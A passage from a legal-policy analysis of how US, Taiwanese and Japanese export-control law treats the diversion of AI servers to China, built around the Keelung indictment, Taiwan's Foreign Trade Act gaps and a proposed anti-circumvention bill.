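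The maximum civil penalty per violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Bureau can also revoke licences and ban a person from exporting. It can impose a civil penalty without proving wilfulness, so an exporter can be liable for an honest mistake about a destination.

For large shipments, the civil maximum can be far higher than the criminal fine. If the ten servers sold for $5 million, one illegal re-export could lead to a civil penalty of $10 million. US prosecutors allege a much larger diversion in a case involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Super Micro, an American manufacturer. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a scheme of that size, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of prison and forfeiture.

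These penalties deter a foreign dealer only if the United States can reach the dealer or the dealer's assets. American courts do not normally begin a criminal trial without the defendant present, so prosecutors need the person in custody. The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan. It has one with Japan, but extradition generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Prosecutors could wait for the dealer to travel, or charge an accomplice in the United States.

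Extradition requires conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a gap in local law also weakens the American case. If the onward shipment is not an offence in Japan, American prosecutors may have to base their request on the false end-use statement, which could qualify as fraud or forgery. Without a false statement or document, they may have no offence that both countries recognise.

Gathering evidence abroad raises a similar problem. The American manufacturer can supply serial numbers and sales records, but evidence of what happened after the sale is likely to be in a Taiwanese warehouse, a Japanese freight office or a bank in Hong Kong. American officials need the local authorities to search premises or compel witnesses there, and those authorities may be unable to act unless they suspect a crime under their own law.

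The United States can put a dealer on the entity list or temporarily ban exports to it without arresting anyone. Either measure seriously threatens an established distributor that depends on American products, but a smuggler can abandon a front company after one shipment and register another. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also threatened import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule.

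Congress could strengthen the penalties or give investigators more powers, but any bill on re-export or diversion that it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its present term ends, will lapse. Foreign governments have a more immediate reason to act, because American officials consider a country's export controls when they review chip licences for the five diversion-risk countries. Singapore or Malaysia could improve its companies' chances of getting licences by making diversion an offence under its own law and enforcing it.

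## Taiwan: what the present law punishes

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act already contains an export crime with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The crime covers only shipments to restricted areas, and China is a restricted area only for certain chipmaking machines, so sending AI servers there is not covered. Prosecutors in Keelung accuse a group of sending 74 B300 servers to China, but have charged them with forgery and breach of trust.

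### Permits, crimes and administrative violations

Article 13 of the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019, official English text) requires a permit to export goods that Taiwanese law classes as strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC). Traders must also declare the use and end user truthfully, and get permission before changing either. Some goods enter Taiwan under an import certificate, an assurance from Taiwan that the exporting country's government requires. The certificate holder may not change the importer or send the goods to a third country without permission.

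Article 13 also covers goods passing through Taiwan, but only if their destination is a restricted area. Without a permit, such goods may not pass through a Taiwanese port, change ships there, or enter a bonded warehouse or free trade zone. The ministry decides by notice which goods are SHTC and which areas are restricted, so it can widen or narrow the crime without new legislation.

Articles 27 and 27-2 divide breaches into crimes and administrative violations:

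| Act without permission | A crime (Article 27) if | An administrative violation (Article 27-2) if |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting SHTC | They go to a restricted area | They go anywhere else |
| Redirecting goods that have an import certificate | They go to a restricted area before import | They go to another third country, or the importer changes |
| Changing the declared use or end user after import | The new use is making or developing weapons | The new use is anything else |

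The last row follows the official Chinese text because the English version omits a "not" in Article 27-2, and so appears to make a switch to weapons use both a crime and an administrative violation. Anyone using the English version should check that paragraph against the Chinese before relying on it.

The criminal penalty under Article 27 is up to five years in prison, a short period of detention, or a fine of up to NT$3 million, and a court can combine custody with the fine. The trade authority must also suspend the trader's business for between a month and a year or cancel its registration. For an administrative violation, the authority may impose a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspend the trader for the same period or cancel its registration. The maximum fine is the same for both, so Article 27 mainly adds custody. Article 31 weakens suspension by letting traders complete earlier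 deals once the authority has verified them.

A company can be fined under Article 27 for a crime an employee commits in the course of business. In one prosecution under the Act, Taiwan's High Court (臺灣高等法院) dismissed appeals by the prosecutors and GIGAIPC, a subsidiary of the computer maker Gigabyte, over exports by a sales manager. According to the judgment, the company had a duty to train its staff in export law and check their compliance.

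### Why servers bound for China fall outside the crime

The ministry's 2022 notice names six restricted areas: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, mainland China, Sudan and Syria. The restriction on mainland China covers only twelve kinds of equipment for making semiconductor wafers, including lithography, etching and deposition machines. All other SHTC sent there come under the rules for non-restricted areas. An exporter without a permit can therefore go to prison for shipping an etching machine to a Shanghai chip factory, but faces at most an administrative penalty for shipping an AI server to a data centre in the same city. The restriction still covered only those twelve kinds on 2 November 2026, according to 王彥婷 and 許家瑞's *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026), a report by Taiwan's public television service.

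The gap dates from 2012. China was then a restricted area for SHTC in general, but that May *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012) reported that the ministry planned to remove it from the restricted list except for wafer-making equipment. In 陳鈺馥's *中國未列入高階晶片「管制出口地區」 經民連籲國貿署速修行政命令* (2026), Lai Chung-chiang of the Economic Democracy Union, a campaign group, says officials made the change to smooth trade talks with Beijing.

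Officials describe the purpose differently. The head of the trade administration told legislators in June 2026 that the twelve restrictions were meant to protect Taiwanese industry's competitive advantage, according to *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理* on the United Daily News website (聯合新聞網). At the same hearing, legislator Chung Chia-pin said that Taiwanese companies used to send chips to China for assembly into products sold in the United States. A general ban would have disrupted that trade, while a ban on machines made it harder for Chinese factories to compete.

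Either explanation would account for a list that covers machines but leaves out finished chips. Neither purpose had much to do with limiting China's computing power, which is the main aim of the American controls. NOWnews reported that economy minister Kung Ming-hsin agreed in July to review the twelve items because circumstances had changed. The government has since promised criminal penalties for export offences involving AI hardware.

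### What the entity list adds

Taiwan also keeps its own entity list, which has included Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip-design company, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, since June 2025. The list had more than 10,800 names in September 2025, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*, and more than 11,660 by November 2026, according to the ministry.

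The entity list works through Taiwan's catch-all control. Under the notice, goods on no control list still count as SHTC if their end use or end user may involve the development or production of nuclear, biological, chemical or other military weapons. The notice sets out eight circumstances in which officials will treat a sale as meeting that test, and the first is that the buyer is on the entity list. A server sold to Huawei is therefore SHTC because Huawei is on the list, and officials do not have to prove that Huawei would use it for weapons.

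The other circumstances are warning signs, such as a buyer who refuses to explain how the product will be used, a product that does not match the buyer's business, a freight forwarder named as the final recipient, or a strange shipping route. These signs matter for diverted servers because a smuggler can name a new front company on the paperwork instead of a listed buyer. An exporter that ignores them may need a permit even if the buyer is not on the list.

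Taiwan's trade administration grants an export permit if it finds that the sale carries no risk of weapons proliferation, as it explained in November 2025 in 聯合新聞網's *經濟部預告：先進半導體設備等18項列入高科技貨品出口管制清單*. 貿易署's *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖* (2024), the administration's chart of its review process, shows that officials can consult the agency responsible for the goods, Taiwan's missions abroad and an American counterpart before they decide. Under this proliferation test, a Chinese cloud company with no military links might have a reasonable chance of getting a permit for B300 servers, although the United States would presume denial.

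Under the Act, an unlicensed export carries a prison term only if the goods go to a restricted area. The entity list brings more goods under the permit requirement, but it does not turn administrative violations into crimes. An unlicensed sale of servers to Huawei in Shenzhen would therefore be an administrative violation, because China is not a restricted area for servers. A breach of the entity-list requirement is thus less serious than Law.asia's *A tougher regulatory framework is set to redefine how critical semiconductor technologies* suggests, which warns that an exporter who deals with a listed entity without approval may face five years in prison or a fine of NT$3 million (about US$95,300).

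### Illegal, but not a crime

News reports have described AI server exports to China as both "illegal" and "not a crime" in Taiwan. Both descriptions can be correct if the servers are SHTC, because exporting them to China without a permit breaks Article 13 but carries an administrative penalty under Article 27-2, not a criminal one under Article 27. "Illegal" may also refer to American law, which reporters do not always distinguish from Taiwanese law.

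It is less clear whether a B300 server is SHTC. The server probably falls below the performance limit in the older computer entry, and Taiwan's control list has no equivalent of 3A090. In its November statement, the ministry said it was still studying how to control advanced chips, which suggests that the existing list does not fully cover them. An exporter could send the server to China without breaching Article 13 if no other list entry covers it, the buyer is not on the entity list and there are no warning signs.

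Taiwanese customs officers demanded an SHTC permit for B300 servers in the Keelung case. They may have found a list entry that applied, such as one for encryption or networking functions, or they may have used the catch-all because the shipment looked suspicious. A list entry would make every unlicensed export of the same model a violation, while a catch-all decision would apply only to shipments with similar warning signs.

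### The Keelung case

On 20 May 2026, Keelung prosecutors and the coast guard searched twelve places and took in three men who ran information technology companies. Prosecutors suspected them of using forged official documents and making false entries in business documents (林, 2026, *輝達晶片高階AI伺服器遭偽報出口中國！ 3業者遭基檢聲押禁見*). The men had allegedly planned to get AI servers through customs by swapping or relabelling goods. Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called the case Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling.

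Each server had a market value of about NT$10 million, or US$316,000, according to Taiwan News. Jacobs, in *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling*, put the number of servers involved at about 50. Jacobs probably meant the 56 that the authorities stopped before export, because the larger number that had already reached China became public only later.

Investigators then moved up the supply chain, and on 29 June they searched the Taiwan offices of Super Micro, which built the servers, as well as the distributor Albatron and the data-centre company Chief Telecom. The next morning, prosecutors asked a court to detain three more people (王, 2026, *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*).

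On 24 August, prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery, including a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two employees of Super Micro's Taiwan unit. They charged a ninth person in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China* (2026). Reports that count only eight defendants leave out the related case. Two of the eight also face charges in that case under Taiwan's securities law, according to 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器輸陸案…檢起訴9人！輝達、美超微台灣分公司都有人成被告*.

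The fullest account of the indictment is 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme began in February 2025, when the owner and the general manager of Feihu (飛虎), a Taiwanese server trader, arranged to control a company in Japan so they could resell servers through it. The owner is now a fugitive.

To buy the servers, Feihu had to pass the manufacturers' own checks. It had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, declare the end use and end user, and promise not to resell the servers. For orders of eight or more servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site.

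Prosecutors say insiders helped Feihu pass each check. A Super Micro sales director allegedly explained the review process in advance and asked the Nvidia manager for an allocation of servers. Albatron's general manager arranged for his company to buy the servers and advance the money, so that Super Micro would not examine where Feihu's funds came from. A manager at Chief Telecom helped make it look as though Feihu was renting a working server room.

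On 8 September 2025, Feihu's general manager signed a statement that named Feihu as the end user and Taiwan as the country of installation, and acknowledged that American export law applied. Inspectors visited the server room two days later. According to prosecutors, Feihu presented a price quotation as its lease and concealed that the room could not support 130 servers. Super Micro's American parent approved the sale.

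Feihu received the servers in three deliveries, of two, 64 and 64. Its original buyer could not pay, so intermediaries allegedly found Chinese customers. The servers then took these routes, according to the indictment:

| Date in 2026 | Servers | Alleged route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Indonesia, then China |
| February, in two shipments | 24 | Indonesia, then China |
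| 11 April, leaving Japan | 8 | Japan, Hong Kong, then mainland China |
| Not exported | 56 | Intended for the same company in Japan |

Customs officers became suspicious of the last shipment and asked for an SHTC permit. The man handling the exports allegedly applied for one with documents he had pasted together from Super Micro's web pages. The case became public before the trade administration had issued a permit.

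Prosecutors put the profit from the 74 exported servers at more than NT$600 million. 联合早报's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, citing the prosecutors' press release, reports a profit of US$21,205,531 after deducting the cost of the servers. The alleged profit is about NT$8 million per server, more than twice the maximum administrative fine. If the trade authority fined Feihu the maximum for each of the five shipments that carried the servers out of Taiwan, the fines would total NT$15 million, or 2.5 per cent of the alleged profit.

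Prosecutors asked for five-year sentences for the Nvidia manager, both Super Micro employees and a trader who introduced Chinese buyers. They sought three years for the managers from Feihu and Chief Telecom, and 18 months for the man who handled the exports. They recommended leniency for Albatron's general manager, who had confessed.

Nvidia said it would work with the authorities, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators led to the arrests of two former employees. Public television still described the case as an indictment on 2 November, so apart from the confession, the claims against the defendants remain allegations for a court to test.

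### Why prosecutors relied on other crimes

The most likely reason there is no export charge is that the facts do not fit Article 27. China, Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong are not restricted areas for servers under the notice. Article 27's provision on changes of use after import would require evidence that someone used the servers to make or develop weapons, but the published allegations describe commercial resale.

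Breach of trust broadly means betraying a duty to a person or company whose affairs one handles and causing them a loss. The alleged victims are therefore Nvidia and Super Micro. Prosecutors say the defendants undermined the companies' sales controls, damaged their reputations and share prices, and caused customs to inspect their exports so strictly that deliveries were late and the companies incurred contractual penalties.

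This approach works only because the manufacturers had strict rules and employees who allegedly helped to break them. A manufacturer without such rules would be harder to present as a victim. If a buyer deceived the manufacturer without inside help, nobody would have betrayed a duty to the company. The defence may also argue that Super Micro was paid for all 130 servers, and that a fall in its share price had other causes. Prosecutors would not need to prove loss to a company if the law made the export itself a crime.

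The forgery charges depend on what the documents say and who made them. The pasted web pages are the clearer example of forgery, because someone allegedly created false material and submitted it to a government office. Feihu's general manager signed its end-use statement in the company's own name, so that document was authentic even if its contents were false. It fits the offence of making false entries in business documents, which prosecutors mentioned in May, better than ordinary forgery.

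If the court accepts these charges, the defendants could face prison terms similar to those under Article 27. AP reported that the five years sought for four of them was the maximum. A conviction would deter insiders and people who falsify paperwork, but it would not make it a crime to send a truthfully declared server to China.

Prosecutors outside Keelung are also pursuing such trade. In October 2026, New Taipei prosecutors charged ten people over restricted, military-grade chips from two American companies. The group allegedly resold the chips to Hong Kong, with China as their final destination, according to Focus Taiwan's *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China* (2026).

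### The test shipment under Taiwanese law

The test shipment closely resembles the alleged shipment of eight servers through Japan and Hong Kong. It begins with a sale inside Taiwan, which Article 13 does not normally cover because nothing has left the country. If the servers had been imported as SHTC with a declared end user, the buyer would need permission to pass them to someone else, but breaking that rule is a crime only if the new use involves weapons.

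The buyer's false statement about the Taiwanese data centre could support a charge over false business documents. Breach of trust is less certain, because in the test shipment the buyer lies to the dealer, and a customer does not usually manage the dealer's affairs. For that charge, prosecutors would have to find someone at the dealer or manufacturer who knew about the plan and helped with it.

The flight to Japan is an export, so it needs a permit if the servers are SHTC. Proof that China was the planned destination is decisive under American rules. In Taiwan, it may help to show that the servers needed a permit, but it does not make the export a crime, because neither Japan nor China is a restricted area for servers. Whether the later flight from Japan to Hong Kong is an offence depends on Japanese law.

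Changing the goods or the customer produces different results:

| Export from Taiwan without a permit | Result under the Foreign Trade Act |
|---|---|
| Ten B300 servers to an unlisted company in mainland China | Administrative violation if a list entry or the catch-all applies; otherwise no breach of Article 13 |
| The same servers to Huawei in mainland China | Administrative violation |
| The same servers to a missile developer in Iran | Crime |
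| An etching machine to a chip factory in mainland China | Crime |

If the etching machine went to Hong Kong first, a prosecutor would also need evidence that the mainland was its real destination when it left Taiwan, because the notice restricts exports to the "mainland area" and does not mention Hong Kong.

If the servers in the test shipment are not SHTC, the trade authority could still use Article 17, which forbids exporters and importers to perform contracts in bad faith or damage Taiwan's reputation. The authority could argue that the buyer did both by promising to keep the servers in Taiwan and then sending them to China. The maximum fine is again NT$3 million. At the profit alleged in Keelung, ten servers would earn the buyer about NT$81 million, so the fine would be less than 4 per cent of the profit.

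## Taiwan: two ways to create a direct export offence

Taiwan could make it a crime to send AI servers to China in two ways. The economy ministry could add the servers to the goods it restricts for mainland China, which would bring them under an existing offence in the Foreign Trade Act that carries up to five years in prison. Or the legislature could pass a bill creating a new offence that carries up to ten years. By mid-November 2026 neither had happened. The two proposals treat shipments through third countries differently, and for the test shipment this matters more than the difference in maximum sentence.

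### What Taiwan promised the United States

Some of the pressure to act comes from a trade agreement that the two sides signed in February 2026. Its formal parties are the offices that represent them in the absence of diplomatic relations. Article 5.2 of American Institute in Taiwan and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade Between the United States of America and Taiwan* contains the export-control commitments. Some of them go beyond what a ministerial notice can do:

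| Taiwan's commitment | Could a notice under the present Act fulfil it? |
|---|---|
| New measures against diversion of advanced chips, advanced computing items and machine tools to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Mostly, for goods leaving Taiwan |
| Alignment with American export rules, particularly the foreign direct product rule | In part, by copying the American thresholds |
| Administrative and criminal enforcement against violations and smuggling | In part, by widening the existing crime |
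| A catch-all control for national security that is not limited to weapons of mass destruction | Probably not, since Taiwan promised "necessary legal reforms" |
| Controls on intangible technology | Probably not, for the same reason |

The commitment on the foreign direct product rule is the hardest to interpret. Taiwan can control chips leaving its own ports without such a rule. The American rule is useful mainly for goods already abroad, so a Taiwanese equivalent might require a Taiwanese permit when a reseller in Japan sends a Taiwan-made server to Hong Kong. The agreement does not specify this. According to the ministry's summary, as reported by 聯合新聞網, Taiwan's rules are simply to stay consistent with the American ones.

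Article 5.2 sets no deadline, although elsewhere the agreement gives Taiwan six months to accept American approvals of medical devices. If the United States believes Taiwan has failed to comply, it can act under its own law, after consultations where practicable. It may also take Taiwan's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls, which could help Taiwanese companies that need American licences.

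Taiwan's cabinet was to submit the agreement to the legislature for approval, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US, Taiwan Sign Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin said on 1 July 2026 that the legislature had not yet passed it, NOWnews reported. The ministry nevertheless cites the agreement as a reason for its plan. A Taiwanese court could not convict anyone for breaching the agreement itself, so its promises affect traders only once Taiwan writes them into its own law.

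### Adding AI servers by notice

In an interview on 12 October, Kung confirmed that the ministry plans to control AI servers and advanced chips, but declined to say when the controls would take effect, The Straits Times reported. To create the crime he described, the ministry has to add servers to both the control list of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC) and the restricted-area notice for mainland China.

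The ministry's last big update changed only the control list. In November 2025 it published a draft adding 18 items, including quantum computers and masks for the most advanced chipmaking machines, according to the financial news site 鉅亨網. The ministry says it added items from the same fields in February 2026. Because the restrictions for mainland China stayed the same, someone who sends a newly listed quantum computer to Shanghai without a permit commits only an administrative violation. Adding AI servers only to the control list would therefore not create the promised crime.

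That update took about three months from draft to control list. At the same pace, a draft on AI servers published in December 2026 would take effect around March 2027. Preparation has already taken longer than three months. 聯合新聞網 reported that Kung told legislators in June that work on the legal changes had begun. He said the science council had to determine which chips to control, and the security and customs authorities also had to be consulted. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that the ministry was discussing the same question with Washington at the time.

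The science council is responsible for setting the technical limit. Bloomberg reported in June that Taiwan was considering a threshold based on computing power, according to TechNews. A limit copied from the American entries would easily cover the B300. The notice should also list servers separately, as the American list does, and specify whether the restriction on mainland China includes Hong Kong.

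The larger weakness is that the official text of Article 27 does not mention indirect routes through a third country. An exporter whose air waybill lists Tokyo as the destination will argue that the goods went to Japan. The prosecutor can reply that if the exporter planned from the start for the goods to reach Shanghai, the journey was a single export to China with a stop on the way. That argument is fairly strong if the exporter had already found the Chinese customer, but weak if the Japanese buyer found one later.

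Existing regulations may help the prosecutor. The news site Newtalk reported that Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party, said in June that they already treat some shipments to unrestricted areas as illegal shipments to restricted ones if certain conditions are not met. But a defendant could argue that a ministry may not use regulations to extend a crime beyond the words of the statute.

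A notice would also extend the Act's transit rule to AI servers. A server made in Malaysia would then need a permit to be transferred between planes in Taipei on its way to Shanghai. But Article 27 does not list transit among its crimes, so prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone over a shipment that only transited Taiwan.

### The legislators' bill

Chung announced his bill on 26 June 2026 at a press conference with the Economic Democracy Union. He complained that Taiwan's list of controlled goods had grown to more than 10,000 items while the list for China had stayed at twelve, and called the narrower list a "back door". He said he hoped a change in the statute would push officials to close the gap.

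The proposed Article 13-2 would forbid anyone to export "specified integrated circuits", key materials for semiconductor wafers, components and manufacturing equipment to mainland China without a permit, according to 聯合新聞網. Article 27-3 would punish violations with up to ten years in prison, and a court could add a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. The existing Article 27 lets a court impose a fine alone, which this wording does not, so a convicted smuggler has a better chance of avoiding prison under Article 27.

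The anti-circumvention clause applies the same penalty to anyone who ultimately gets the listed goods to mainland China by transshipment through a third place, resale or another indirect method. For the Tokyo air waybill, the prosecutor would no longer have to argue that Japan was only a stop, because the clause covers the whole route.

It may, however, require proof that the goods arrived. Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes an attempt only where a provision expressly says so, and the offence as reported is complete when the goods reach the mainland. Without an attempt provision, prosecutors might have no export offence to charge when customs officers stop servers before they reach China, as they did with the last Keelung shipment. The existing Article 27 has the same gap. Legislators could close it by punishing attempts, or by defining the crime as exporting the goods intending them to reach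 China.

The bill would also create a list of countries, regions, organisations and individuals that mainland China substantially controls or directs, or that evade export controls for its benefit. The ministry would publish the names, and exports to them would need a permit. Since the list can include regions, the ministry could add Hong Kong. It could also add a company in Japan that had bought servers for Chinese customers. Unlike most breaches involving the existing entity list, a sale to someone on the new list could apparently be a crime.

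The bill's explanatory reasons describe the list more loosely, as covering those that *may* be under Chinese direction or control. This looser test would let officials act on less evidence, but it would also make it harder for a company to disprove a link. In either version the list is of little use against a newly registered front company, so the anti-circumvention clause matters more.

Although the smuggling of AI servers prompted the bill, its description of the goods does not mention servers. A prosecutor could charge the export of the eighty chips inside the ten servers, but adding "and computers containing them" to Article 13-2 would be safer.

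The bill's controls on wafer materials and components go well beyond AI and could affect supplies to Taiwanese-owned factories in China, such as TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which makes about 20,000 wafers a month using older processes. The extent of the effect depends on the detailed lists, which the ministry would still publish. Liu Meng-chun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, expects the lists to concentrate on advanced chips, which he estimates make up about a quarter of all chip types.

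The bill makes confiscation of the illegal gains mandatory, according to Taiwan's public television service. This adds less than it seems to, because the Criminal Code already requires courts to confiscate the proceeds of crime, and either proposal would make exporting the servers a crime. The mandatory suspension of a trader's business, by contrast, applies to the acts listed in Article 27. Legislators who want the suspension to apply to the new offence should say so in Article 27-3 and check that the fine on companies applies too.

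### The hearing of 2 November

At the legislature's public hearing on the bill, most academics wanted tighter controls on China, but several academics and lawyers thought the ministry could impose them without a new article, according to 聯合新聞網. Law professor Lin Ching-fu proposed a separate list of high-tech goods for mainland China under the existing Article 13. He would also put the substance of the bill into that article to avoid creating two overlapping systems.

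Lin's other criticisms apply to both proposals. 呂 reports him as saying that Russia is not a restricted area, although the trade agreement covers it. The bill also leaves out software and technology, so an engineer who emailed a chip design to Shanghai would not commit the new offence. Officials may, in Lin's view, lack a clear statutory basis for controlling such transfers, and a notice could not supply one.

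He also wanted fines to rise with the value of the goods, and cited the US$2.5 billion Super Micro case in the United States as an example. The bill's maximum fine of NT$10 million is roughly the reported market price of one B300 server. A fine set as a multiple of the transaction value would increase with both price and quantity.

The lawyers were more worried about honest exporters. Tseng Hao-wei, a law firm partner, supported effective controls but said companies must be able to tell which transactions are allowed. He and another lawyer, Kuan Yu-cheng, wanted the law to distinguish exporters who know about a diversion from those whose customers deceived them. Kuan added that small Taiwanese companies can do little to trace where their customers send chips.

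The general criminal law already meets part of this demand. Under the Criminal Code, carelessness is a crime only where a statute makes it one, and neither Article 27 nor the reported text of the bill does. A dealer who believed a convincing false statement should therefore not go to prison, but one who foresaw the diversion and accepted it could, because the Code treats that as intention. Careless exporters can still face administrative fines, so they would benefit from official guidance on which checks are enough.

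A third lawyer, Cheng Yu-fan, asked what remedy an exporter would have if officials penalised it at shipment. She said typical consignments are worth US$2 million to US$3 million, so one such decision could threaten a company's survival. She preferred a notice because officials can adjust it as circumstances change. They can also add goods to it quickly, which Tseng's clients presumably fear. A fixed consultation period and a short transition for existing contracts would reduce the problem.

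The hearing shows little about what the chip industry thinks. TSMC's three representatives did not speak, and Chung, who chaired the session, apologised that companies in the Hsinchu science park had received the invitation too late for their views to be collected.

In comments reported by 聯合新聞網 around the time of the hearing, Liu called the bill a declaration of policy in response to American concerns and expected enforcement of either version to fall short because supply chains are global. The ministry listed more specific problems: advanced chips are small and valuable, many smaller companies have no internal system for export compliance, friendly governments apply different controls, and Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad without importing chips.

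These are good reasons to doubt that a new offence would stop the trade, but they are a weak case against creating one. The Keelung investigators reconstructed the alleged routes even though they had no export crime to charge.

### How China might respond

Beijing could retaliate by restricting trade with Taiwan as a whole or by targeting individual companies. Wang Guo-chen, also of the Chung-Hua Institution, told the hearing that Taiwan should not be afraid of economic coercion. He argued that China's earlier bans on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, had a limited effect because Chinese provinces depend on exporting them. China also buys few Taiwanese farm products, so it has little left to cut there.

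That is reassuring about general trade measures but less so about targeted ones. In July 2025, a month after Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its entity list, China banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese organisations, including aerospace and drone companies. Beijing accused them of supporting Taiwanese independence and did not present the ban as a response to the listing. The ban still showed that China can target individual Taiwanese organisations with little harm to itself. Companies with factories or large customers on the mainland are the most exposed.

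Wang warned Taiwanese companies about Chinese security reviews and blocking bans, which forbid companies to comply with another government's restrictions. Under rules issued in January 2021, China's commerce ministry can prohibit compliance with a foreign law that it considers unjustified and extraterritorial. A Chinese company that loses business because someone obeyed the foreign law anyway can sue for compensation. A Taiwanese supplier with a subsidiary in Shanghai could therefore be sued there for refusing to deliver a server, even if delivering it could lead to a prison sentence in Taiwan.

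The 2021 rules fit American law better than Taiwanese law. They cover foreign measures that reach beyond a country's borders. A Taiwanese ban on exports from Taiwan is territorial, and Beijing would be reluctant to call Taiwan's law foreign. China has other ways to punish a company, but the risk under these rules would grow mainly if Taiwan claimed power over re-exports from third countries, as one reading of the trade agreement suggests.

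American rules already block most sales of these chips to China, so a narrow Taiwanese notice banning the same chips would end few lawful sales and give China little new to retaliate against. Taiwan's chip and server makers mostly fill orders for American customers, who apply for any American licence themselves, the ministry said in 聯合新聞網's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). The bill's controls on materials and components could affect much more legal trade and give China a stronger economic reason to respond.

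### Where each proposal stands

After the hearing, 聯合新聞網 reported that the ministry prefers to use a notice and intends to control advanced chips and computing equipment first and machine tools later. In its 17 November statement on the new American rule, the ministry said it would continue to exchange views with Washington on control methods, but it announced no text or start date for a Taiwanese restriction. Since a notice needs no vote, an exporter shipping in December 2026 should check the ministry's lists on the day of shipment.

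The bill had reached a public hearing in the legislature's economics committee by 2 November, but it still needed committee approval and the legislature's final votes. The ministry says it respects the legislators' right to propose the bill. 聯合新聞網 interprets this as not opposing the bill, which is weaker than supporting it. Bills in Taiwan lapse at the end of a legislative term, and the present term runs until January 2028.

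It also needs votes from other parties, because Chung's party does not have a majority. The opposition Kuomintang has its own draft, a "chip national security" law meant to keep the most advanced research and production in Taiwan. The leader of the smaller Taiwan People's Party called that direction worth discussing, while Chung suspected it was an attempt to obstruct chip trade with democratic countries, according to a report from May. The parties therefore agree that some control of chip technology is legitimate, but the opposition's draft addresses a different problem. A compromise could easily become a broader law on technology leaving Taiwan and take longer to pass.

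The ministry could make direct exports a crime by notice now, and ask the legislature to amend Articles 13 and 27 to cover what a notice cannot do well: indirect routes, attempts, technology, and a catch-all for national security. Doing both would fit the trade agreement better than either proposal alone.

### The test shipment under the two proposals

Suppose the ministry's notice lists B300 servers and restricts them for mainland China, or that the bill passes as reported and a court accepts that it covers chips inside servers. For shipments made after that date and without a permit, the results would probably be:

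| What happens to the ten servers | Ministry's notice | Legislators' bill |
|---|---|---|
| They fly directly from Taiwan to mainland China | Crime, up to five years | Crime, up to ten years |
| They reach the mainland through Japan and Hong Kong, as planned from the start | Administrative violation at least; a crime if the court treats the whole journey as one export to China | Crime, up to ten years |
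| They stay in Hong Kong | Depends on whether the notice covers Hong Kong | Depends on whether the ministry lists Hong Kong or the recipient |
| Customs officers stop them before they leave Taiwan | Probably no completed export crime | Probably no completed export crime |
| A Japanese buyer first decides to resell them after they arrive in Japan | Probably no crime by the Taiwanese exporter | No crime by an exporter who neither knew of nor accepted the resale |

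In the last case Taiwan would also have difficulty charging the Japanese buyer, even under the anti-circumvention clause. The Criminal Code generally covers acts that take place at least partly in Taiwan. With some exceptions, it covers offences that Taiwanese citizens commit entirely abroad only if the minimum sentence is three years or more. The bill sets a maximum of ten years and, as reported, no such minimum. If a Taiwanese citizen first thought of the resale while living in Tokyo and arranged it entirely from there, the case would probably fall under Japanese law.

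Neither proposal directly punishes the first step in the test shipment, when the buyer in Taiwan obtains the servers with a false statement about where they will be used. The buyer has exported nothing at that point. If the plan is discovered while the servers are still in a Taiwanese warehouse, prosecutors would again depend on the law of false documents.

The Legislative Yuan's legal bureau, which advises legislators, recommended in July that controls on SHTC apply at an earlier point to prevent indirect exports, according to the Taiwanese edition of The Epoch Times. Legislators could do this by requiring permission whenever a listed server changes hands or leaves its declared site within Taiwan. American law already controls such in-country transfers. Requiring a permit for every domestic resale would burden many data centres that have no plans to export, so legislators might limit the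 duty to large orders, or require only a notification with serial numbers. Under a notification duty, moving the ten servers out of the named data centre without telling the authorities would itself be a violation, and investigators could act before anyone arranged to fly the servers to Japan.

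## Japan: a general export offence and the question of whether AI servers fall under it

Japan punishes the unlicensed export of listed goods with up to seven years in prison, whatever the destination. Its control list has included advanced AI chips since 28 May 2025. The list appears to have no matching entry for the servers that contain them, so a prosecutor would have to show that sending a server abroad also counts as exporting the listed chips inside it. That argument is strong, but it depends on the economy ministry's interpretation of its own list.

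### How the offence works

The offence is in the *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (FEFTA, 1949), which the government publishes in English through Japanese Law Translation. Article 48 requires permission from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to export goods that the Cabinet has specified on security grounds. Article 25 requires permission to provide people abroad with the technology for designing, making or using such goods. An engineer in Tokyo who emails the design of a listed chip to Shanghai therefore needs a permit, even though no goods leave Japan.

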